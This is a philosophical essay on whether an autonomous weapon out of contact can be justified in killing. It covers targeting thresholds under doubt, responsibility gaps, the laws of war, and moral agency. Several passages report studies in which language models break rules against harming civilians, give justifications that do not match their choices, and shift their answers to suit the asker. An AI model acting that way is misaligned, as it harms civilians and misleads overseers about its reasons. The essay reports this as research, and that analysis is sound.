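The count has some ugly implications. Suppose the chance of an attack is 30% and the machine can only fire or hold fire. Firing would lead to 2.8 expected deaths and holding fire to 3.0, so the count favours firing on a boat that is probably harmless. Over 100 such boats, the machine would kill 280 fishermen to save 300 sailors. If the supply ship had 100 sailors aboard, the threshold for firing would fall below 4%, and the count would favour firing on boats that were 96% likely to be harmless.

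In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) objects that any approach that merely balances expected harms would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians. He argues that soldiers must at least reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before intentionally killing that person, however much good the killing might do.

The laws of war also have a rule about doubt. Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol, which Lawfare quotes, provides that a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. These articles apply to fighting at sea only where it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. For ships, the usual reference is the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), a statement of the law by experts, not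 a treaty.

The *San Remo Manual* exempts even an enemy's small coastal fishing boats from attack, as long as they are innocently employed and obey orders to stop or move out of the way. A boat that disobeys may lose its protection. Attacking it is then allowed only if nothing else will work, the boat has become a military objective or may reasonably be taken for one, and the harm to civilians would not be disproportionate. When in doubt, attackers must presume that an exempt vessel is not contributing to military action.

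Taken literally, the presumption would stop the machine from firing when it is 60% confident, since a 40% chance that the boat is harmless is plainly a doubt. But it would also stop the machine at 95%. Lawfare observes that nobody currently claims that even the slightest doubt rules out an attack. The presumption must therefore apply only above some level of doubt, and lawyers haven't agreed on what that level is.

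The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* explains that the Pentagon's revised Law of War Manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The earlier text denied that customary law contained such a presumption, and warned that fighters might exploit one by hiding among civilians. A lawyer who had advised on targets complained, also for the Lieber Institute, that doubt "almost always exists" and that nobody had told commanders how much certainty they needed.

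Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, doubt that any single threshold would reflect how armed forces choose targets. *Deontological Distinction in War*, a reply to Haque, would set the threshold at the balance of the evidence, so the target must be more likely than not to be a combatant. At 60%, the escort ship would narrowly pass that test. It might fail Haque's, since 60% is weak support for a belief that the boat is attacking. If the boat had ignored a warning, the machine would have a much better case on either test.

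None of this refutes the view that good reasons justify the decision. Its supporters can accept that some reasons, such as a substantial chance of killing a civilian, can't simply be summed with the others. The presumption also concerns what is known about the target and applies even to approved shots, so an officer who confirmed an attack on a boat that was 96% likely to be harmless would violate it too.

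### Rendulic and Petrov

In the autumn of 1944 a German army under Lothar Rendulic retreated from Finland into northern Norway, where it removed most of the population of Finnmark and destroyed the houses, roads and ports. Rendulic feared that Soviet troops would soon follow by land and sea, but cold weather and short days made reconnaissance flights almost impossible. The Soviets did not pursue him on the scale he expected. His judges at Nuremberg accepted that, in retrospect, the evidence could well show the destruction had been unnecessary.

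They still acquitted him on this charge, but convicted him on others. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, they asked whether he had kept "within the limits of honest judgment", given how things stood when he decided. The acquittal rested on what Rendulic could see of his own situation, not on the fact that Hitler had ordered the destruction.

Under the principle lawyers call the Rendulic rule, a commander is judged by the information reasonably available to him when he decided, not by what came out later. The rule is now well established. In announcing its revised manual in 2023, the Department of Defense affirmed that commanders may act on "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time".

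The tribunal decided only that Rendulic had committed no crime, so it may not have endorsed evidence-relative justification, even though its rule looks like an endorsement. It said that he "may have erred in the exercise of his judgment", which is consistent with the view that he had an excuse but no justification. His case also concerned property, and the tribunal found no evidence of deaths directly due to the evacuation. A mistaken belief that would excuse burning a village might not justify killing the people in it.

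*The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* notes a dispute over whether a mistake must be reasonable, or only honest, to clear someone of a crime, which makes the rule harder still to apply to machines. It makes sense to ask whether a general was honest, because he may be inventing his excuse years afterwards. For a machine, it is more useful to ask whether its conclusion was reasonable given its data, and engineers could examine that without settling whether a machine can be honest.

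Stanislav Petrov also made a judgement that nobody could confirm in time. He was a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The system was also new, and ground radar showed nothing, though missiles would not have come within its range for some minutes. He later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

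Petrov's reasons were already good when he picked up the telephone, before the absence of missiles showed everyone that he had been right. They would have been just as good if he had died before the radar could confirm his judgment. We would expect this if the argument from reasons is right.

Petrov's situation only partly resembles the escort ship's. He was not out of contact, he had no power to launch anything, and he was advising against escalation. If he had been wrong, Soviet leaders would have lost several minutes of warning, which might have mattered a great deal, but they could still have changed their minds when radar picked up the missiles. The ship cannot take back a shell once it has fired. Petrov's case therefore supports acting on one's own judgement when that means holding back, but gives much less support to acting on it when that means killing.

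### Owing someone a justification

The main objection to the argument is that good reasons alone do not justify a killing, because someone must also answer for it to other people, above all the victims and their families.

T. M. Scanlon developed one version of this idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He held that an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it could reasonably be rejected by someone. We should therefore be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), put more weight on people's authority to make demands of one another. If a man is standing on your foot, your pain is a reason for anyone to want the foot moved. But you can also demand that he move, which gives him a reason that depends on your authority to hold him to account.

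Scanlon's test depends on what people *could* reasonably reject, not on what they actually agree to. An act can therefore be justifiable to someone who never hears the justification, or who hears it and refuses to accept it out of grief. A test that required actual agreement could not be met here, because the fishermen will never assent to their own deaths and no officer's confirmation would count as their assent.

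Scanlon's approach may also help to determine which reasons are good enough. He was reluctant to let many people's complaints, whether small or large, simply add up against one person's. Suppose we therefore compare the complaints of a single sailor and a single person in the boat, based on the evidence. If the machine holds fire, the sailor faces a 60% chance of death. If it fires, there is a 40% chance that it kills an innocent person in the boat. The sailor has the stronger complaint, but only because an attack is more likely than not. The threshold for firing is then 50%, however many sailors are aboard, which matches the balance of the evidence proposed in *Deontological Distinction in War*. Other ways of applying Scanlon's test would give other figures, but this one would protect people who are probably fishermen without requiring anyone's approval.

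Darwall's version is harder to answer. If being under an obligation means being answerable to others, a killing for which nobody can answer seems defective however strong the evidence about the boat. But if a policeman shoots a gunman to save a hostage and dies of a heart attack a moment later, the shot seems no less justified because he can never account for it. The gunman's family may be owed an explanation, but withholding it would be a separate wrong and would not make the shot less justified.

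A defender of Darwall could reply that the policeman was the kind of being who could have answered, and that a machine perhaps isn't. This is a good reply, but it would apply equally to a machine with a perfect radio link, as would the claim that a machine cannot hold a commission.

The objection does have force against the people who launch the machine. If they know it will keep no records, they have chosen to subject whoever it kills to a death that nobody will be able to account for properly. That is a reason, possibly a strong one, not to launch it. But that reason existed before the boat appeared, and it doesn't help the machine decide whether the boat is about to attack.

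### Arkin's claim about machines

If good reasons can justify a machine's decision, its justification depends largely on how well the machine responds to reasons. Around 2010 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He thought the human standard was low enough for machines to beat, though he didn't expect them to be perfect.

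Arkin relied partly on a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by needlessly damaging their property or hitting or kicking them. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. More than a third said that torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to get important information. Angry soldiers were more likely to report mistreating civilians, and Arkin pointed out that a robot need not feel anger or fear.

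A robot also need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. This is probably his best argument, and it is why an uncrewed escort ship could put itself in the boat's path. But it covers only the risk to the machine, and when the machine is guarding the supply ship, waiting could still endanger the ten sailors.

Arkin also mentioned the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. The ship's instruments showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A machine that read the altitude would not have made that mistake, though it might have made others.

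The comparison was between a forecast about machines and data about humans. Arkin said it was too early to know whether his project, which included software to restrain armed robots, would succeed. In a paper published by UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, he still thought use in battle was likely "a decade or two away".

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, has since tested language models, which Arkin didn't have in mind, by putting three of them in command of states in 90 simulated crises. All three broke the rule against attacking civilian objects, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Arkin expected machines to stay calm because they have no emotions to cloud their judgement, but a measure of the civilian harm these models would tolerate rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it.

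Applying military rules seems harder than knowing them, at least for small models. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), twenty models scored between 81% and 95% on questions about the rules. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. The best kept mostly within the law, but models small enough to fit on portable hardware broke it in nearly 70% of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information or compressed the models to save memory.

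This is a problem for machines that are out of contact, because they can't use a data centre and have to run on whatever computer they carry. A small drone, unlike a warship, has no room for a large one. But models that reasoned explicitly before answering broke the law less often, and stronger models have appeared since these tests.

Comparisons with people are more relevant. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a war game between the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. It also cites studies in which models changed their decisions when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again unchanged, and one in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. The language a model reasons in is not a reason for or against a nuclear strike, so if the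 model's decision depends on it, the reasons the model gives probably don't fully explain the decision, even when they are good ones.

So Arkin's prediction hasn't come true for the models in these tests, but it could still come true for others, and human conduct also changes. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since it gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm. That figure isn't an error rate, so it can't be compared with a machine's, but it suggests that the number of civilians killed depends partly on what governments and commanders care about, and the same people would choose the machine's settings.

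## The view that a machine cannot be justified at all

Some people think that only a moral agent can be justified or unjustified, so it is a mistake to ask whether the escort ship's machine was justified in firing on the boat. They think a machine in command of weapons, however well it calculates, is in the same position as a guard dog that bites a burglar. The dog does what its owner wants, and the burglar may have no grounds for complaint, but it would be odd to say that the dog was justified. It can't consider whether biting is right, and nobody could reasonably demand that it account for the bite.

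One might reply that we judge the decisions of things that aren't moral agents. A chess program's move can be sound, and medical software can reach the diagnosis that the evidence supports. The ship's shot might likewise be the one that the reasons favour. A defender of the view can accept this. If lightning had sunk an attacking boat, that would also have been the better outcome, but the lightning would not have been justified. To call someone justified is to say that he met a moral requirement, and lightning is not subject to any. So the defender can accept the count of expected deaths and deny only that the machine is the one who ought to act on it.

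Philosophers who hold such views often also conclude that it is wrong to send these machines to war. Their best-known argument is about responsibility.

### Sparrow's argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that nobody may have enough control over what a learning machine does to be responsible for it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and the AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

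His argument has five steps:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does, unless they were negligent.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. So it is wrong to send such a weapon to war.

Sparrow defends the first step as a matter of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, so he objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

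The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer takes on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also do things that its makers could neither predict nor control. Blaming the makers for those actions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces would rather hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair if the weapon is merely unpredictable. But if it really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence the choice without determining it, and we would be punishing him for a decision he didn't control.

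Holding the machine responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. We could lock a robot up or destroy it, but it is hard to imagine it suffering in a way that mattered to us. If it did, we would owe it compensation for any mistaken punishment, and its destruction in battle would trouble us as much as the death of a soldier, which such machines were built partly to avoid.

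Sparrow grants that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expected armies to drop the requirement because battles would become too fast for people and enemies would attack the communications links. He seems to have been right about the links, since the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar flew without one, if Kokhanovskyy described them accurately.

The argument works only if a machine can be independent enough to take the decision to kill away from its commander, but not independent enough to be responsible for it. Sparrow thinks child soldiers show that this is possible. A child can choose whom to shoot, and his commander doesn't fully control the choice, but the child doesn't understand enough about killing to deserve punishment. So Sparrow says nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians.

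But this seems wrong about child soldiers. If a warlord gives a rifle to a ten-year-old who then shoots a villager, most people would blame the warlord for the villager's death as well as for what he did to the child. He controlled whether the child had a rifle, even though he didn't control where the child aimed. More of the blame falls on the warlord because the child is innocent, and more might fall on a commander because a machine is innocent.

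### The people who took the risk

Schieman defends this view in *The Soldier's Share*. He argues that blame in war is always shared between the soldiers who kill and the commanders who direct them. His main example is Steven Green, an American private who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi, and shot her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived its rules to enlist Green despite his criminal record. Before the murders he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people. Schieman blames Green fully, and he also blames the leaders who kept him armed, without reducing Green's share. Because a machine can't share blame, Schieman treats it as a sophisticated tool and leaves all the blame with the people who delegated the killing to it.

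MacIntosh (2017) similarly compares deploying a robot with sending a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol. In each case we appoint a deputy whom we don't directly control, and morality and law already have ways of dealing with deputies. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, agrees that the operators remain responsible, because the machine can act only within the limits they gave it. But he counts this against the weapons, since the operators would have to take the blame for particular decisions they could neither predict nor control. That seems unfair only if they had no choice about the risk, and a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do can choose not to deploy it.

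Blame is easy to assign in Green's case because his leaders had plenty of warning. Suppose instead that engineers tested the escort ship's machine for two years and found it well calibrated, and that the admiral knew the local traffic and gave careful orders. The machine fires at 60% and kills 4 fishermen. If firing was the best option on the evidence, nobody was negligent, and it is hard to say whom to blame.

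In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that a robot may kill wrongfully with nobody to blame, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. They think the crucial question is whether the people who deploy it impose a fair risk on others. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* summarises their two conditions: the machines must endanger non-combatants less than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. On their view, a few wrongful deaths from well-made robots would be nobody's fault, just as nobody is to blame when a bridge properly built to survive a 500-year storm collapses in a 1,000-year storm.

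The Gradient's article objects that the same reasoning would excuse soldiers. If an army trained a battalion so well that it posed less risk to civilians than any before it, and one of its soldiers then committed a war crime, we would still want to know whether he deserved punishment. But this is true because the soldier is a moral agent who chose to commit a crime. Anyone who thinks machines aren't moral agents can therefore apply the bridge standard to machines and a different one to soldiers.

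A human officer with the same evidence might also have killed the fishermen, and if he had judged it carefully, nobody would be to blame for that either. The bombing of the surrendering column is different because, if the machine is a tool, either someone failed to test it properly or it had a terrible defect that nobody could have found. Such a defect would leave a real gap in responsibility, but armies can withdraw a weapon after it fails this way once, so the gap needn't be typical in the way that Sparrow's objection requires.

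Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and Respect*, concedes that autonomous targeting has a stronger case in some restricted domains than critics usually admit, but defends the intuition that something is still wrong with it. As Madock (2024) explains in *Robot warfare*, Sparrow argues that we have to treat our enemies as persons even in war, and he takes the public's revulsion at autonomous weapons as a sign that killing with them fails to do this. But the revulsion might fade as people get used to the weapons, and it would be strange if familiarity alone made the killings respectful.

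### Volunteering to answer for it

Sparrow's first step requires only that someone "should accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible", so perhaps a person could volunteer. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that someone of sufficiently high standing could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, even if the agreement were that person's only connection to its actions.

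This partly answers the complaint that blaming the commander is unfair. An admiral who freely signed such an agreement and understood the risks can't object when people hold him to it. He might have to resign, and the fishermen's families would have someone to question and someone who owed them compensation.

It is less clear that the agreement could make him guilty. A father who pays for a window his daughter broke takes responsibility for it, but he didn't break it. If the families are owed an explanation and some form of repair, a volunteer can provide them. But if justice requires punishing someone who did wrong, he can't satisfy it by volunteering to be punished. His taking the blame may also make it easier for everyone else to avoid scrutiny. Someone should still ask whether the engineers cut corners, even if an admiral has accepted all the blame.

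### Blaming the machine

The article in The Gradient disputes the fourth step of Sparrow's argument, claiming that a future robot could deserve blame without being able to suffer. On this account, blame marks an act as wrong and tells the wrongdoer so, in the hope that he will acknowledge it. A robot could appropriately be blamed in this way if it could do wrong, recognise criticism, and change how it classified similar situations. The internal state that prompted the change would be "machine guilt", which wouldn't have to be painful.

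Punishment is harder, because punishment that does no harm may not count as punishment. The article accepts this and introduces the term "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. If we punish people to teach them, deter others or condemn what they did, punishment* could do the same. If it lacks only the pleasure of making a wrongdoer suffer, the article counts this against the pleasure rather than against punishment*.

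This is a good reply to the claim that punishing a machine is absurd. But the article also allows that engineers might build the robot to correct itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong, in which case punishment would teach it nothing more. Deterrence seems no better as a reason to punish it. If the escort ship's software also runs on thirty other ships, scrapping one computer won't frighten the rest, and engineers can correct every copy at once. The remaining reason is to express condemnation, but the people who built and sent the machine could do that without destroying anything, by admitting that the killing was wrong.

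People seem willing to blame machines. The Gradient's article describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game where players had to find seven items. Robovie told them that they had found only five when they had found more. Afterwards, 65% of the players held the robot accountable to some degree, while none would have held a vending machine accountable. Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* cites a study in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for mistakes such as giving patients too much radiation. In another study, people blamed a delivery robot more when it made more of its own decisions.

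These studies measured what people attribute to machines, and people can be wrong. Experimenters controlled Robovie from out of sight, but 71% of the players thought it was acting on its own. Hellström treats responsibility as something we assign to others in varying degrees, and suggests that designers could use such findings to discourage people from blaming robots when they shouldn't. John Danaher, whose work the Gradient article discusses, worries instead that people who want retribution but don't think the robot deserves punishment may look for a scapegoat among its makers.

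### Judgement and rules

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two objections to autonomous weapons that were meant to hold however much the technology improved. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out one of them as follows. Machines can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be reduced to rules. It can't be, so machines can't exercise moral judgement.

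Support for the second premise comes from philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. Suppose the escort ship has a rule to fire on any boat that ignores two warnings. A boat ignores both because a man aboard is bleeding to death and the supply ship has the only surgeon within fifty miles. We could add an exception for medical emergencies, but then attackers would fake them, and we would need another rule for telling which emergencies were real.

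Philosophical Disquisitions replies that engineers needn't write the rules, because a machine could learn from examples instead. That reply is stronger now than it was in 2015, because language models learn from enormous quantities of text. Companies also train them to follow written principles, but nobody has to write out a complete moral code first. A defender of the view could answer that the trained model is still a set of rules, written in billions of numbers. The second premise would then have to mean that no computation of any length could match human moral judgement. McDowell's argument doesn't show this, since it was about codes that a person might draw up and apply.

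So the objection probably fails as a claim about every possible machine, but it is still a good reason not to send the escort ship to sea with only a short list of orders.

### Two soldiers, one shot

The other objection would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that machines might be better than soldiers at spotting targets and reacting in time. Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates this with a soldier who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. The objection is to the 95% of the machine's attacks that are correct, because the machine doesn't carry them out for the right reasons. According to Madock, the three philosophers think it doesn't act for any reasons at all. To act for a reason, one has to regard something as counting in favour of the act, and they think a machine can't.

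Two hypothetical soldiers, Dunn and Hale, each shoot an enemy machine-gunner as he fires on their platoon. Both shots are lawful. Dunn fires because it is his duty to protect the others. Hale fires because he hates the gunner's people and has been hoping for a chance to kill one of them.

Something is clearly wrong with Hale. But if his motive made the shot unjustified, he should have held fire and let the gunner go on killing his friends. He could not have made the shot justified by firing from duty instead, because people can't change their motives in a second. Both shots seem justified, though Hale's shows something ugly about him. T. M. Scanlon defended a view of this kind in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), arguing that an agent's reasons usually affect what an act shows about the agent more than whether it is permissible.

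Hale's hatred also makes him dangerous, because he might shoot the gunner even if the gunner surrendered. This danger explains much of our unease about soldiers like him, and about the sociopaths to whom Purves and his colleagues compare machines. If we assume that Hale would always stop when the law required it, the unease shrinks. Some of it may remain, and many people wouldn't want an army made up of such men. But not wanting to recruit them doesn't show that each lawful shot they fire is wrong.

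What the agent knows, however, can affect whether an act is justified. In 1850 an English court upheld the conviction of a constable named Dadson, who had shot a fleeing wood thief in the leg. The law allowed constables to shoot fleeing felons, and the thief's previous convictions made his crime a felony. But Dadson hadn't known about those convictions, so they could not justify the shooting. Hale did know about the machine gun. A machine that fires because it has detected a gun is more like Hale than like Dadson, provided that its data can serve as knowledge.

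A machine also doesn't share Hale's hatred. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) points out that soldiers don't always act as they ideally should, and argues that weapons that can't act for the wrong reasons are better than troops who can. This is a fair answer if wrong reasons are worse than none. Purves and his colleagues could agree, since they think the missing reasons count strongly against autonomous weapons but could be outweighed by a large enough advantage in other respects. But then their argument is about whether to use the machines, and it no longer rules out that a killing by one could be justified.

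Madock tries to refute both them and Sparrow with an ideal war, in which robots fight only robots and all the people stay at home. He says that both theories would forbid such a war, which would be absurd. The example doesn't seem to work, because the war causes no deaths for anyone to answer for, and the machines never decide to take a life.

### Agency without experience

If a machine could be a moral agent, it would make sense to ask whether its decision was justified. Many who deny that a machine could be one think moral agents must be conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be them.

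Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders rejected this requirement in 2004. They define an agent as anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if what it does can cause moral good or harm. The escort ship's machine might well qualify. But they distinguish accountability, which could lead us to modify or remove the machine, from the kind of responsibility that would make it blameworthy. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls accounts like theirs highly revisionary. Someone who thinks that machines can't be justified could accept everything Floridi and Sanders say and reply that they have changed the meaning of "moral agent".

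Companies are a more familiar example. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group can be fit to be held responsible if it faces choices that matter morally, can form judgements about them on the evidence, and controls which option it takes. A company can meet these conditions without having feelings of its own, and List has since drawn the parallel with AI. However, as Semler notes, a company still contains conscious people. Somebody in it can be sorry when it apologises, while an uncrewed escort ship has nobody aboard who could be.

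Semler's own argument avoids both problems. Semler keeps the usual demanding conditions for moral agency and tries to show that a machine could meet them without consciousness. A moral agent must be able to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons, and understand why they are reasons. Semler thinks none of these requires feelings. Just as a person blind from birth can have the concept of red, a machine that felt no pain could know that people try to avoid pain and that causing it is usually wrong, and it could treat these facts as reasons against firing.

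The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that feelings are how people usually notice such reasons and act on them, but may not be the only way. We sometimes do the right thing even when our feelings pull us towards something else. And if we learned that someone had made a long series of good moral decisions without feeling anything, we wouldn't conclude that moral reasons had played no part. This seems right about responding to reasons but is less convincing about blame, because part of the point of blaming someone may be to make him feel what he did. Semler accepts that some of our practices would make no sense for an agent without feelings, but holds that it could still deserve praise or blame.

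Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models come close to acting for reasons. A model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and then picks one partly at random. Keshet argues that randomness doesn't make this a choice and that the model has no commitments of its own, so reasons don't guide what it writes. He is surely right about randomness. He also argues that a mapping from inputs to probabilities fully describes how the model works. This is weaker support for his conclusion, because a complete physical description of a brain wouldn't mention reasons either, and people still act for them.

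Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, has a more specific doubt. He thinks moral judgement requires the ability to step back from any goal and ask whether it would be right to pursue it, which a system that only maximises a fixed reward can't do. He sees no reason to think a machine with this ability would be impossible to build, but it would hold itself to a standard independent of what its owners wanted. Bellaby thinks nobody should put such a machine in a weapon, because it might disagree with its orders. But soldiers might also disagree with their orders, and we generally admire a soldier who refuses to fire on prisoners.

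### What the tests measured

Whether present AI systems respond to moral reasons is partly an empirical question. Researchers now distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is being able to give them for morally appropriate reasons, as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains. A model that had memorised the right answers would perform well without being competent.

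*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scored language models on five abilities: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them with moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information was missing. The models did well on standard cases, which make the relevant features obvious. But when the researchers hid those features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than humans at finding them. These harder cases are closer to the escort ship's situation, since nobody will tell the machine there is a child on deck.

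A machine has to weigh the relevant features correctly as well as find them. A model that listed every moral consideration might still give too little weight to the one that should have stopped it from firing.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used a scale of stages of moral development to compare the explanations that 13 models gave in moral dilemmas with the choices they made. Some models gave sophisticated justifications for choices at a much lower stage. The paper suggests that models may have learned to imitate the sound of moral reasoning, and calls this "moral ventriloquism". People also make up good reasons for what they were going to do anyway, so the finding doesn't set machines apart, but it does make a model's explanation weak evidence of what produced its decision.

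One could instead look inside the model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers could read moral categories from a model's internal activity. It also reports that models' verdicts on concrete cases may depart from the principles they endorse, and that their justifications may change to suit who seems to be asking. So a model may contain the morally relevant information without consistently acting on it.

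None of this work tested whether a model cares about anyone or could deserve blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, but that conclusion follows from a strong definition, not from an experiment. A more direct test of responsiveness to reasons would check that a model's decision changes when a morally relevant fact changes, such as whether the boat's crew had raised their hands, and stays the same when an irrelevant one changes, such as the colour of the boat. The models that recommended fewer nuclear strikes when reasoning in Japanese would have failed the second part. A well-trained guard dog also lets go when a burglar lies down, so even a machine that passed both parts might not satisfy someone who thinks that machines can't be justified.

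### The decision as an event

If this view is right, the machine's decision to fire is an event, like the opening of a dam's floodgates, and we should ask whether people were justified in letting it happen. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) takes roughly this position on near-future weapons, which "can only malfunction or make mistakes" and get their goals from us. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, likewise hold that if a machine can't understand the value of the life it takes, whoever deployed it commits the wrong.

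People would have to justify the policy they set for the machine rather than the individual shot. When the admiral sent the escort ship out, he didn't know that this boat would approach it, so he was choosing a policy for every boat the machine might meet. He could have known how often fishing boats came near supply ships in those waters, how well calibrated the machine was, and how likely it was to lose contact. Suppose it met 100 boats, each with a 60% chance of attacking. About 160 fishermen would die if it always fired, about 600 sailors if it always held fire, and about 60 sailors if it always blocked the boat's path. An admiral who could have had the machine block boats, but set it to fire, would find it very hard to defend those 160 deaths.

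The arguments about thresholds and doubt therefore still matter, but they apply to the people who choose the machine's settings. These people can't defend themselves by saying that the machine decided, because on this view a machine can't take over their decision. They are still responsible if the link is lost, since they knew it might fail and sent the machine anyway.

If they took every care and the fishermen still died, the deaths would be like those in the collapse of a well-built bridge. But a bridge doesn't aim at anyone, and the fishermen's families may find it hard to accept that a weapon merely failed in the same way when it had tracked the boat for several minutes before firing.

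## The view that rules beforehand and review afterwards can replace confirmation

Before an uncrewed escort ship sails, an admiral decides what it may shoot at, where, and for how long. If it loses its radio link, it still has those orders, and when it returns, someone can go through its records to find out why it fired. Some people think the orders and the later review can replace confirmation. They argue that a machine out of contact is acting on authority it received earlier, and that the people who gave it that authority will have to answer for the result.

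Supporters of this view don't ask a human to approve each target, but they don't think good reasons are enough to justify a shot. They think a shot that the ship's orders didn't allow would be wrong even if the evidence supported it, and that a shot the orders did allow might still be wrong if nobody could ever examine it. People who deny that a machine can be justified could agree, because people give the orders and conduct the review.

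### Mission command

Before radio, navies had to delegate to people they could not contact. In October 1805, before the Battle of Trafalgar, Nelson sent his captains a memorandum explaining how he meant to break the enemy's line. He knew that gun smoke would hide his signal flags. Nelson wrote that a captain who could not see or understand the signals could not "do very wrong" by placing his ship alongside an enemy's.

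Prussian generals developed this kind of delegation into a doctrine in the nineteenth century, and many Western armies now teach it as mission command. A commander tells his subordinates what he wants to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. Soldiers call his statement of purpose the commander's intent. For example, a lieutenant might have orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy can't cross the river. If his radio fails and he sees the enemy wading across at a ford two miles away, he should go to the ford, because the commander's intent was to stop the crossing, even though the literal order was to hold the bridge.

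The commander delegates the method, and sometimes the choice of objective, but he still sets the purpose. The lieutenant remains bound by the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which state when troops may use force. He can't shell a village just because it would help him hold the river. The arrangement also depends on trust, since the commander has usually trained with his subordinates and has some idea of what they will do.

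Testing might give an admiral similar grounds for trusting a machine. But the escort ship could act on his intent only if it could recognize when sinking a boat would defeat the purpose of his orders. A weapon that matches shapes to categories can't, so its commander has to give it limits instead of a purpose.

### The letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes four letters by hand, one for the captain of each submarine that carries the country's nuclear missiles. A captain may open his letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that nobody with authority to give him orders is alive. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the captain's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office, so the public has never learned what they said. The options are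 reportedly to retaliate, not to retaliate, to put the submarine under an ally's command, or to let the captain decide.

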